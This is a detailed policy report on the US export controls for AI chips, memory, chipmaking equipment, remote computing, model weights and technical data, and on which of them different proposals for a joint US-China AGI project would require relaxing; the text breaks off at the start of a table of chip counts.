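# Which AI export controls a joint AGI project with China would have to relax

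## What the export controls cover and what it means to relax one

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted what companies may supply to China for building and running advanced AI. Most of the restrictions are in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules under which the US Commerce Department controls civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes these rules and decides who gets a licence. The restrictions are meant to hold back China's military modernisation, weapons design and mass surveillance, according to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

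Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do nearly all the intellectual work people do. If the United States and China tried to build one together, the project would run into US export controls almost immediately, because it would bring Chinese participants close to the computing that the controls keep away from them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has several controls on different things, and it can relax one without changing the others. It can also relax a control for a single building or for a whole country, which is an important difference.

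### From the machine to the model

The controls affect six layers of the AI supply chain: chipmaking equipment, high-bandwidth memory, advanced AI chips, remote access to computing, model weights and technical data.

The export controls cover chipmaking equipment. A chip factory runs silicon wafers through a long series of specialised machines. According to Mondaq (2023), a legal news service, the controlled machines include those that grow crystal layers on a wafer, etch it, deposit films on it, print patterns on it with light, heat-treat it and clean it.

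Such factories make both main components of an AI chip: the processor, which does the arithmetic, and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it working. SIA (2025), the US semiconductor industry's trade association, describes AI accelerators (another name for these chips) as processing logic that often comes with HBM and networking. The two components can come from different companies or countries, so a government can control them separately. For two years the United States controlled only processors. Its hardware controls concentrated on them until BIS added memory in December 2024, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*.

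Training a leading AI model takes a cluster, a very large number of AI chips wired together in a data centre. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes how firms lease time on large clusters and build high-end systems without importing a chip. Export law had trouble covering this because it developed around things that cross borders. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips And Formally* (2026), BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside the EAR because the seller ships nothing to the user. A November 2026 rule reversed this for large-scale use by Chinese companies.

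Training produces a set of model weights, the numbers that make up the finished model. A developer can keep the weights on its own servers and answer users' queries over the internet, or it can hand over the file. Handing over the file gives up far more control, because the developer can cut off a user of its servers at any time but cannot recall a copied file. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model.

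Every stage of the chain depends on technical data, including chip designs, manufacturing recipes, training code and the working knowledge of engineers.

Access to a later stage of the chain can substitute for access to an earlier one. A researcher in Beijing who queries a model hosted in Virginia needs no AI chip in China, and a company that buys finished chips needs no chipmaking machines. Access to an earlier stage can also substitute for access to a later one, though more slowly. A country that can make its own chips has less need for a licence to buy them, and in 2022 BIS justified its equipment controls by arguing that domestic production is another way for China to get advanced chips.

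### How the regulations work

An exporter works through a series of questions to find out whether a shipment needs permission. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Steps for Using the EAR* lists them in order, starting with whether the EAR apply.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, everything located in the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so is everything of US origin, wherever it is. A foreign-made product is also subject to the EAR if controlled US parts make up more than 25% of its value (10% for a few countries under the strictest embargoes, which do not include China). For certain chipmaking machines bound for China there is no minimum share, so one controlled US chip inside the machine can be enough. Published information and the results of fundamental research are not subject to the EAR.

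The foreign direct product rules reach furthest. If a California company designs an AI chip, a factory in Taiwan makes it and a buyer in Shanghai orders it, the chip never enters the United States. But because the factory used American software and machines, the chip counts as a "direct product" of US technology, and BIS can require a licence for the sale. Mondaq's article on the memory rules says the version for chipmaking equipment covers virtually every such machine in the world. That is a fair description of potential jurisdiction, but in practice BIS limits each rule to particular combinations of goods, destinations and users, so a Japanese machine shipped to a factory in Germany will usually fall outside the rules.

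An item that is subject to the EAR does not necessarily need a licence. That depends partly on whether it is on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). For example, 3A090 covers advanced AI chips above set performance limits. The 3 stands for electronics and the A for finished goods and components. Chipmaking machines are in 3B, related software is in 3D, and related technology, meaning technical know-how, is in 3E. Items that are subject to the EAR but not on the list are labelled EAR99 and usually do not need a licence.

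The licence requirement then depends on the destination. China is in Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. The group also includes Belarus, Cuba, Iran and North Korea, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips And* (2026). For advanced AI chips, the requirement also applies outside China to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent is, so a Chinese cloud company needs a licence for its data centre in Frankfurt much as it would for one in Shanghai.

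Where a licence is necessary, everything turns on the review policy, the attitude with which officials open the application. There are three in common use:

- Under a *presumption of denial*, the answer is no unless the applicant can show good reason for an exception.
- Under *case-by-case review*, officials weigh each application on its facts.
- Under a *presumption of approval*, the answer is yes unless something is wrong.

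A licence requirement is mainly paperwork if it carries a presumption of approval, but close to a ban if it carries a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Supercomputer,” “advanced-node integrated circuits,” and semiconductor manufacturing equipment end use controls* (2025), which is section 744.23 of the EAR, uses both presumptions as well as case-by-case review. China and companies with Chinese headquarters generally face a presumption of denial. But an end user with its headquarters in the United States or certain partner countries gets a presumption of approval, unless a Chinese entity holds a majority stake in it. A site's ownership can therefore matter as well as its location. This exception isn't enough to get the chips themselves approved, because those on the control list also face a separate review policy, with a presumption of denial for nearly all powerful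 chips bound for China.

A licence exception is a standing permission in the regulations that lets an exporter ship without applying for a licence if the shipment meets certain conditions. Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* describes an exception from December 2024 that allows limited exports to certain less advanced chip factories under strict conditions.

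Other rules restrict exports by use and user, and they can cover goods that the list does not restrict. Under section 744.23, a supplier needs a licence for any item subject to the EAR, which would include a valve or a drum of solvent, if it knows the item will help make chips at an advanced Chinese factory. The same section covers a range of ordinary chips if they are to go into a "supercomputer" in China. The separate Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a risk, and its December 2024 update added 140 designations, by Mondaq's count. Section 744.6 restricts what American citizens and companies may do to support the development or production of certain chips in China, even where no American goods are involved.

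Finally, BIS can impose a licence requirement on a single company without changing the published rules. It sends an "is-informed" letter telling the company that it now needs a licence for a named item because of an unacceptable risk of misuse. Under section 744.23, BIS can give this notice orally, as long as a signed letter follows within two working days. The method is quick and leaves competitors unaffected. BIS used it in June 2026 in its letters to Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

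### Three ways to relax a control

Relaxing a layer means letting what it controls reach China, or Chinese participants, where it could not before. BIS can do this by repealing the control, changing its review policy for all of China, or giving permission to one site or organisation. In public debate, people tend to call all three "lifting" export controls, although they differ greatly in what they let through.

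Suppose a joint project wants 20,000 AI chips at one data centre near Shanghai, and BIS currently applies a presumption of denial to licence applications for those chips.

Under *repeal*, BIS deletes the licence requirement. The project's supplier could then ship the 20,000 chips without a licence, and any other supplier could sell to any other Chinese buyer that is not separately barred. Nobody would cap the total or record who uses the chips. Several rules may cover one shipment, so BIS would have to find and remove each one that requires a licence. For example, if BIS struck AI chips from entry 3A090, a large cluster might still count as a supercomputer, and section 744.23 would then require a licence for many of the same chips.

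The most recent repeal shows that removing a rule can leave parts of it in force. In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme that included a control on the weights of the most advanced AI models. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but did not remove it from the EAR until November 2026. The removal ended the weights control, ECCN 4E091. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists that control's foreign direct product rule, two licence exceptions and an authorisation for trusted data centres as also removed. However, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) notes that one licence exception and the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for chips stayed in force.

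A change of review policy keeps the licence requirement but changes the presumption officials apply when they review applications. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip somewhat behind the company's best, and comparable and weaker models from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Exporters must certify, among other things, that American customers will not have to wait and that total shipments of the product to China will not exceed half of what they ship for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before they are exported.

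The rule was narrow in form, and BIS expected it to bring only about 100 more applications a year. But Tang and Tran cite an estimate that it would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were likely to make that year. If BIS did the same for the chips in the example, the project could apply for its 20,000, but every AI company in China could apply too, and the project would have no special claim to approval.

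The January rule covers exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies located elsewhere, so a Chinese company might get H200s in Shanghai but should expect a refusal for the same chips in Frankfurt. If a joint project were based outside China, a relaxation for China may therefore not cover its Chinese participants.

*Permission for one site or organisation.* BIS could approve 20,000 chips for one named recipient at one address, on conditions it chooses, and continue to refuse everybody else. It could do this without changing the regulations, because a presumption of denial still allows it to approve individual applications. If the project expected many shipments, BIS could instead write the recipient into the rules. The United Arab Emirates is an existing example. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026),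 most transfers of advanced chips to the country need a licence, with a presumption of approval, but no licence is needed if the recipient and all the end users are on a list of approved organisations.

Based on the H200 estimate, a policy change can allow the export of about fifty times as many chips as the example project requested, whereas the site licence allows 20,000.

That figure holds only if the chips stay where they are. Tang and Tran are sceptical about enforcement inside China, where companies can redirect chips after import and use shell companies to hide the real user. Their doubts concern ordinary commercial sales, where the American side sees little after delivery. A joint project could have American staff on site, which should make checks easier but would not guarantee that they catch every violation.

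The three ways also differ in how easily Washington can reverse them. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence. It can also change its review policy or restore a repealed control by issuing a new rule, and US law does not require prior notice or public comment for such a rule. These steps do not recover chips that have already been delivered.

### What counts as necessary

A layer of the controls has to be relaxed only if the project cannot run otherwise, and only as far as the project needs. If a licence for one data centre is enough, the project does not need a new policy for China, let alone a repeal.

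The data centre near Shanghai needs chips, so some relaxation of the chip control is necessary for it. Beijing might also agree to take part only if Chinese factories may buy advanced chipmaking machines. Relaxing the control on those machines would not pass the test, even as a condition of Beijing's joining, because the data centre's chips arrive finished and it would run equally well without the machines.

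Beijing's demand that a control be relaxed differs from an engineering requirement because it is negotiable. Negotiators might reduce the demand, trade another concession for it, or discover that it was a bluff, but no agreement can make a cluster run without chips. If Beijing does refuse to sign without the machines, the demand stops the project as surely as an engineering requirement would. It is also risky to infer what Beijing would ask for from what a project would use. Tang and Tran report that after Washington opened the way for the H200, Beijing approved imports only selectively and reportedly warned companies against buying foreign chips unless they had to. Mixing the two kinds of reason makes every control that China dislikes look like a technical obstacle.

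The test also excludes controls that would only make the project slower or more expensive, because the project could still run. Excluding them becomes artificial if the delay is long enough, since a project that finishes years after its competitors has failed for practical purposes. So the answer for some layers will depend on how fast and how large the project has to be.

### The controls in December 2026

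The controls came in three main steps. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. A year later, the bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the chip limits, and a companion rule extended the equipment controls to more machines. A December 2024 rule added controls on high-bandwidth memory and expanded the equipment controls again.

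The table gives the main US instrument for each layer. US allies have their own controls on some of the same goods. For example, Japan and the Netherlands control exports of chipmaking machines. Relaxing a US control would not remove the allied ones.

| Layer | Main legal instrument | Status for China, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking equipment | ECCNs 3B001 and 3B002; section 744.23; foreign direct product rules | In force; presumption of denial |
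| High-bandwidth memory | ECCN 3A090.c | In force; licence required |
| Advanced AI chips | ECCNs 3A090 and 4A090; section 744.23 | In force; case by case for the H200 class if shipped from the US, presumption of denial for stronger chips |
| Remote access to computing | Section 744.24 | In force since 19 November 2026 for large-scale access; case by case |
| Model weights | Formerly ECCN 4E091; is-informed letters to single companies | General control rescinded in November 2026 |
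| Technical data | ECCNs 3D001 and 3E001; section 744.6 on US persons | In force; published information and fundamental research exempt |

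## Four forms a joint project with China could take

By December 2026 no government had publicly proposed building AGI jointly with China. Washington and Beijing have agreed to much less. At their September summit, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping set up talks that the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing models before release and to open a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in all military decisions. No written statement from the meeting included this agreement, according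 to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

A joint project would go far beyond this. The experts in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* did not expect the governments to discuss technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead.

Most outside advocates of cooperation ask for little more. Elon Musk suggested that the two countries' top companies evaluate each other's models before release (Ruberry, 2026, *Musk calls for cooperation between US, China AI labs*). Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues for "AI safety in parallel", which stops short of joint development. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep export controls and access to US models out of the talks. That would exclude even a project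 that only let China use the finished models.

### Proposals from researchers

The plans for an actual joint project come from researchers. These plans differ on where the chips would be located, who would hold the model weights and who would do the research, and those choices determine which export controls would restrict the project.

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes the most centralised plan, in which one highly secure facility would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They argue that if a system can improve quickly during training, checking it afterwards is too late, so development has to happen where somebody can stop it. Member states would ban all other training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations used to train a model, and cloud companies would enforce the ban.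 The United States and China could together champion the treaty establishing MAGIC. The paper leaves aside whether such a treaty is politically feasible.

"CERN for AI" is a looser idea with many versions. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, exists because its machines cost more than most countries would pay alone, and a computing cluster for frontier AI raises a similar problem. Another common comparison is ITER, the experimental fusion reactor in France, which has both the United States and China as members. ITER is a precedent for the two countries sharing a large scientific machine, although a fusion experiment has much less immediate military value than a frontier AI model. Versions of the idea can differ in purpose and membership. The cluster could train frontier models, support medical and climate research, or serve only safety research, and only the first would be an AGI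 project. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) takes up the idea for a US-led group of allies and rejects a joint project with China.

In January 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a plan with a draft treaty. The plan is modelled on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The project's founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. China would be invited to join as a non-founding member, because Forethought presumes Washington would not accept it as a founder. Forethought also leaves Taiwan off the list of founders to make Chinese membership more likely. It labels the plan as work in progress and expects many details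 to be wrong.

Only one of these researchers' plans gives China an equal share, and it predates Forethought's. In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) propose merging a leading American lab with a leading Chinese one, for example OpenAI with DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into it to keep it ahead of every other lab. If both countries always had the best model, neither could gain a decisive military advantage from AI, and neither would have a reason to attack before the other pulled ahead. A promise to share models would not achieve this, because either side could keep a better one secret.

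Two further plans would have the United States and China regulate AI together without building it together. They are relevant here because they cover chips in China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would halt training above 10^24 FLOP, the same limit as MAGIC's. By its figures, training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times that much. The draft includes a joint project only as one possible condition for ending the halt, perhaps decades later. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), from a forecasting group, describes a joint regulatory regime that would use audited sites to track 98.5% of AI chips. Of the plans published in 2026, Forethought's offers China a minority stake and Plan A offers it a share in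 regulation, so neither would give it half of a lab.

### Where the chips would stand

Hausenloy and colleagues want their facility in a neutral and secure place, and suggest Singapore because it has good relations with both the US and China. No chips would have to enter China for a facility there. They also consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs, which would be somewhat less secure. If one of those labs were in China, the project would need chips there, but the paper doesn't discuss this.

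Forethought would put half of the project's computing in the United States and half in the other founding countries. China could not host any of it, even if it joined. Leaders from all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres, to guard against the United States taking them over.

The draft treaty would open another route for chips into China by letting member countries buy frontier chips, which it describes as "H100s or better". The case-by-case policy of January 2026 already covers the H100, an Nvidia chip slightly weaker than the H200, but "or better" would include chips that still face a presumption of denial. The chips that members buy are a reward for joining, and the project would not use them for its own training runs, which would take place in the founding countries. The purchase right therefore fails the test of necessity, although Washington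 would have to relax the chip control to honour it.

Goldstein and Salib do not name a site for OpenSeek, but they want the two countries to split inference compute, the computing that runs a finished model, roughly equally. Sharing the model alone would not preserve the balance of power, because a country with 10,000 times less computing could run 10,000 times fewer copies of it. China's half could come from US-designed chips in China, Chinese-designed chips, or computing time on machines abroad. The last option is the easiest for export controls but fits their argument poorly, because whoever hosts the machines could switch off China's half in a crisis.

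Under the MIRI draft, any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility, whether in China, the United States or elsewhere. Inspectors would have continuing physical access, at least at first. The agreement would not require the United States to send China more chips, since its purpose is to find and monitor chips that already exist.

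MAGIC and the MIRI draft both use export controls, but mainly against countries outside the agreement. MAGIC would also apply them to members that break the rules. Neither would target China if it joined and complied. Current US rules, by contrast, apply to China as a country, whatever it has agreed to on AI. Signing a treaty like these would not change the EAR unless BIS also acted. A facility in Singapore could operate without a change to the rules on shipments to China, but a site near Shanghai could not.

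### Who would hold the finished model

Under MAGIC, the models would stay in the facility, on hardware with no connection to the internet. Members would receive MAGIC's products after checks that they were safe to release, beginning with scientific results such as new medical treatments. In some versions, the consortium would also run a "compute bank" to let outside researchers use its computing remotely under supervision.

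A CERN-style project could share its model with member countries in two main ways. It could let customers in all the member countries query the model on its servers through an application programming interface (API), or it could send the weights to licensed companies or public bodies in each country. If China were a member, only the second would put a copy of the model in China.

Forethought's plan would split the encrypted weights among the founding members, so China, as a non-founder, would hold no part of them. Releasing the weights would take two-thirds of the votes and, in the main version of the plan, the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Votes would be proportional to equity, with 52% for the United States and 15% for the other founders combined. The founders voting together could just reach the two-thirds threshold, so China and the other non-founders combined could neither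 force a release nor block one.

OpenSeek would train one base model and then adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Goldstein and Salib stress that software can be copied at almost no cost, so the country that is behind can catch up at once if the leader shares. They don't say whether China would hold its version or use it on shared servers. Their argument suggests China would hold it because, as with the computing, Beijing would be exposed if Washington could withdraw access.

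### Who would do the research

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology to a Chinese national can count as an export to China even if the person is in California or Singapore. A project can therefore fall under the controls on technical data without sending anything to China.

MAGIC would recruit internationally and select scientists based on expertise, conflicts of interest, security checks and national representation. They would work in separate compartments, sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and accept limits on similar work after leaving. The consortium would vet research before sharing it, even with researchers from member states, because a method for making small models safer might also make large ones much more capable. Hausenloy and colleagues think countries would still join without access to the internal research, for the economic benefits and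 greater safety. China could therefore be a full signatory with few or no scientists in the most sensitive work.

Forethought's plan would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. It sets out no role for Chinese researchers, but China could buy equity, vote, and sit on the board if it provided more than 1% of the investment. The aim, according to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), is to give other countries influence over a few decisions while letting the United States run the project day to day.

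OpenSeek would merge the staff, knowledge and intellectual property of an American and a Chinese lab. Goldstein and Salib consider leaks between the two countries an advantage, because the project's purpose is joint progress. Rules that stopped American engineers from explaining their methods to Chinese colleagues would therefore defeat that purpose, even if every chip stayed in the United States.

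### The four forms

The proposals combine these choices in different ways, but four forms cover what matters for export controls. They differ in whether China helps build the models and, if it does, which chips are located where.

- In the *access-only form*, China gets use of the models or a share of the benefits, but no part in building them.
- In the *outside-China form*, Chinese researchers and officials take part, and all the computers stand outside China.
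- In the *inside-China form*, some US-designed chips stand at a monitored site in China.
- In the *own-chips form*, China contributes computing built on chips designed in China.

A real project could combine these forms, for example with a main cluster in Singapore and a smaller Chinese-designed one near Shanghai. It would then face the requirements of both forms. The table shows the minimum that would have to move under each form and leaves out anything China might ask for in return for joining.

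| Form | What must reach China | What reaches Chinese participants elsewhere | What need not reach either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access-only | Model outputs, products or money | The same, if they are users | Chips, weights, training code, chipmaking equipment |
| Outside-China | Reports to the government; code and remote computing only if researchers work from China | Use of the cluster, training code, technical data, and the weights for some staff | Chips for China's own use, separate memory, chipmaking equipment |
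| Inside-China | Finished chips with their memory, servers and software; the weights of any model that runs there | As in the outside-China form | Separate memory, chipmaking equipment, chip designs |
| Own-chips | Code, data and the weights of any model that runs there | As in the outside-China form, if staff also work abroad | US-designed chips; perhaps also memory and chipmaking equipment |

### Access without a part in building

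The access-only form is the most detailed of the four, because Forethought's draft treaty sets terms for countries that do not join. A non-member "in good standing" would get cheap, restricted API access, the right to trade in AI products, a share of the equity and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it would have to refrain from cyberattacks on members and get permission to train models above 10^27 FLOP. The treaty reserves 10% of the equity for such benefits, with half divided equally among countries and half divided by population. China has roughly a sixth of the world's people, so it would receive a little under 1% of the equity if every country qualified. MAGIC would produce much the same form if China signed but had no scientists at the facility.

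This form can run without sending any hardware to China, but permission from BIS might not be enough to start it. Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access in China, according to Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026), so they would also have to change their own terms. Keeping the weights in Virginia limits what China can learn from a model, but Chinese developers could still use large numbers of its answers to train another model. The US government accuses China of "aggressive, malicious" attempts to extract capabilities from American systems.

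Opening MAGIC's compute bank to China would give more access than an API, because the bank's users could run their own work on the consortium's chips. The control on remote computing would therefore also apply.

### Building it outside China

MAGIC is the fullest proposal for this form, though it is an outline without a draft treaty. A CERN-style cluster in a third country would also fit. Forethought's plan with China as a member is a borderline case, because China would have votes and perhaps a seat on the board but no stated part in the research.

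How much of the project's technology reaches China depends partly on where its researchers work. If Chinese scientists move to Singapore, the project can keep its code and computing inside one building. But Hausenloy and colleagues point out that not all researchers would need to live at the site. A scientist who logs in from Beijing is using advanced chips remotely and probably has training code on a screen in China. That brings in two more layers of the controls, even though the chips have not moved.

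Scientists also go home eventually. Non-disclosure agreements and bans on similar work give some protection, but a court in Singapore could do little to enforce them against a researcher who had returned to Beijing unless the Chinese government chose to help. Some know-how would probably reach China over time, however good the project's physical security.

Ownership also matters, because the chip controls apply to Chinese companies operating abroad. A Singapore facility under Chinese corporate control would find it harder to get chips than one under an independent international body.

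### US-designed chips at a site in China

None of these proposals describes a joint AGI project with US-designed chips in China. OpenSeek could be such a project if China received its half of the inference compute as US-designed chips, but Goldstein and Salib do not discuss export controls or say where the chips would be located.

The monitoring has been worked out in more detail than the project itself. MIRI's inspectors or Plan A's audited sites could be a model for the data centre near Shanghai. With 20,000 chips, each at least as powerful as an H100, the data centre would have at least 1,250 times the computing power at which MIRI would require monitoring. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips so that fewer inspections are needed, but they consider the methods for checking chips remotely immature. Plan A allows one to two years to develop its verification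 technology.

Inspectors can detect a seizure of the site but cannot prevent one. If Beijing took over the data centre, it would have the chips and any weights on them. Chips must load a model's weights to train or run it, so the project could not use the site for its best model without putting that model's weights in China. The project could limit the loss by giving the site less sensitive work, such as testing older models or running small experiments. It would still have to send chips to China, but not its most valuable weights.

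### Chips that China makes itself

The own-chips form is also only a logical possibility. OpenSeek comes closest. Both governments would put their AI investment into it, and China's would presumably include Chinese-designed chips, but Goldstein and Salib do not describe such a contribution.

Chinese chip production does not rule it out. Tang and Tran's estimate for the H200 implies that Chinese factories were likely to make fewer than 500,000 comparable chips in 2026. A site with 20,000 of them would take at least 4% of a year's output, which a government could probably set aside. A site with 200,000 would take at least 40%, and Chinese companies would notice the shortage.

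If China contributed a cluster built with its own chips, the project would not have to send American processors to China, but data would still have to cross the border. If the Chinese cluster and a foreign one trained the same model together, they would have to exchange updates to its weights throughout the run. The project could reduce this exchange by giving the Chinese cluster separate tasks, such as producing training data with a weaker model, but this would make China's contribution less central. Whether China would need to import memory and chipmaking equipment depends on the size of its contribution. It would need to import neither if its factories can make enough chips with what they already have, but a larger contribution could require both.

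## Advanced AI chips

Only the inside-China form of a joint project would require BIS to relax the control on AI chips, because the other three forms don't need chips to cross the border. How far BIS would have to relax it depends on how powerful the chips have to be and how many the site needs.

### What entry 3A090 covers

The regulations measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP). This is the chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Nvidia's H100, for years the standard chip for training large models, does about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Its TPP is therefore

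990 × 16 = 15,840

or about 15,800. The bit length is in the formula because chips work faster on shorter numbers. The H100 does about twice as many operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and 1,980 × 8 gives 15,840 again. When the formats give different results, the highest one counts. Nvidia also advertises speeds twice as high for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros, but these do not count towards TPP.

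The Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote entry 3A090 as two paragraphs in October 2023. Both combine TPP with *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

- Paragraph a covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also covers a chip with a TPP of 1,600 or more if its performance density is at least 5.92.
- Paragraph b covers a band of weaker chips: those with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and those with a TPP of 1,600 or more and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

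The H100's TPP is more than three times the threshold in paragraph a. Its processor measures about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is about 19.

The density limit stops a company from avoiding the controls by dividing a powerful processor into several small ones, each with a TPP under 4,800, for the buyer to wire together. A chip with a TPP of 2,000 and an area of 300 square millimetres has a density of 6.7, so paragraph a covers it. With the same TPP and an area of 1,000 square millimetres, a chip would have a density of 2 and fall outside both paragraphs. A Chinese buyer could still build a cluster from such chips, but would have to pay for much more silicon.

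Nvidia designed the H20 chip for China to fit under these limits. Its TPP is about 2,370, just under 2,400. In 2025 the US government still sent Nvidia a letter requiring a licence to export it.

TPP does not account for memory. The H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as the H100, so it has the same TPP. Its memory is larger and faster, which helps most with running trained models. When BIS relaxed the control for the H200, it added a separate limit on memory speed.

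### The opening for the H200

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and AMD could sell its comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee to the US government, according to JD Supra, a publisher of law-firm notes. Until then the best AI chip Nvidia could legally sell there was the H20. The H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20, according to Business Day's *Alibaba and ByteDance move to secure Nvidia’s H200 chips* (2025).

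For five weeks this left the older H100 still banned on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected that on 15 January 2026 by setting performance limits that cover both the H200 and weaker chips. A chip qualifies for case-by-case review if its TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth, the rate at which it exchanges data with its memory, is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The MI325X narrowly qualifies, with a TPP of about 20,900.

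The rule caps exports of each product at half of what American customers have received. BIS measures this in computing power, counting from the date the product first shipped to commercial customers in the United States. If those customers had received two million H200s, China could receive one million, close to the estimate that Tang and Tran cite. The American laboratory that tests each shipment can check a representative sample.

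The 25% charge is separate from the BIS rule and is a tariff on eligible chips that enter the United States on their way to China, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the chips have to pass through the United States because the new policy applies only to exports from there and requires testing there. The tariff uses the same performance thresholds as the BIS rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may explain why the charge applies to imports. A joint project could pay the tariff, so the United States would not have to relax it.

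BIS approved far fewer chips than companies asked for, and Nvidia seems to have delivered far fewer than BIS approved. From December 2025 to May 2026, companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million chips to China. BIS approved about 880,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*. The chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee released these normally confidential figures in November.

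None of the approved chips had shipped by May, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July that there had been "very few shipments", the South China Morning Post reported. Sales then picked up, and in the quarter to 25 October Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from its Hopper generation, which includes the H200. That was about 2% of its revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. On 17 November the company said it was no longer shipping these chips to China, and gave no reason.

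The $2.4 billion probably represents fewer than 100,000 chips. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, an eight-chip H200 server cost more than $900,000 in mainland China by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. At the earlier price, about $37,500 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 64,000 chips. But CNA reports that about 600,000 H200s are in storage in Hong Kong pending Beijing's approval, and that several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each. A stockpile that large is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, and the sales figure is more reliable because the stockpile figure comes from two unnamed people.

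Trump does not yet want to extend the opening to newer chips. In November he said he would let Nvidia sell Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200's, in "two years or three years", according to The Straits Times' *Trump suggests US can sell Blackwell chips to China in future*. He said Nvidia would have something better by then. His term ends in January 2029, so only the earlier date falls within it.

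Congress may take the decision away from him. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill includes the AI Overwatch Act, which would give Congress more oversight of chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that an updated version would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Congress had not passed the final bill as of early December. If such a ban became law without an exception for a joint project, BIS could not license those chips even for a single monitored site.

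### How many chips a frontier model needs

Suppose the project wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. Chips in a large cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other, so assume that they average 40% of their peak speed. With H100s, the calculation is:

1. A hundred days is 100 × 86,400 = 8.64 million seconds.
2. Each chip does 990 trillion × 0.4 = 396 trillion useful operations a second.
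3. Over the whole run, each chip does 396 trillion × 8.64 million = 3.42 × 10^21 operations.
4. The run therefore needs 5 × 10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^21) = 146,000 chips, or roughly 150,000.

The table gives the result for other chips, based on the peak speeds that Nvidia and AMD publish. The B200 belongs to the Blackwell generation, which OpenAI and Anthropic use to train their most advanced models. The project would need fewer chips from Rubin, Nvidia's newer and faster generation.

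| Chip | 16-bit operations per second | TPP | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Chips for the run | Review policy for China |
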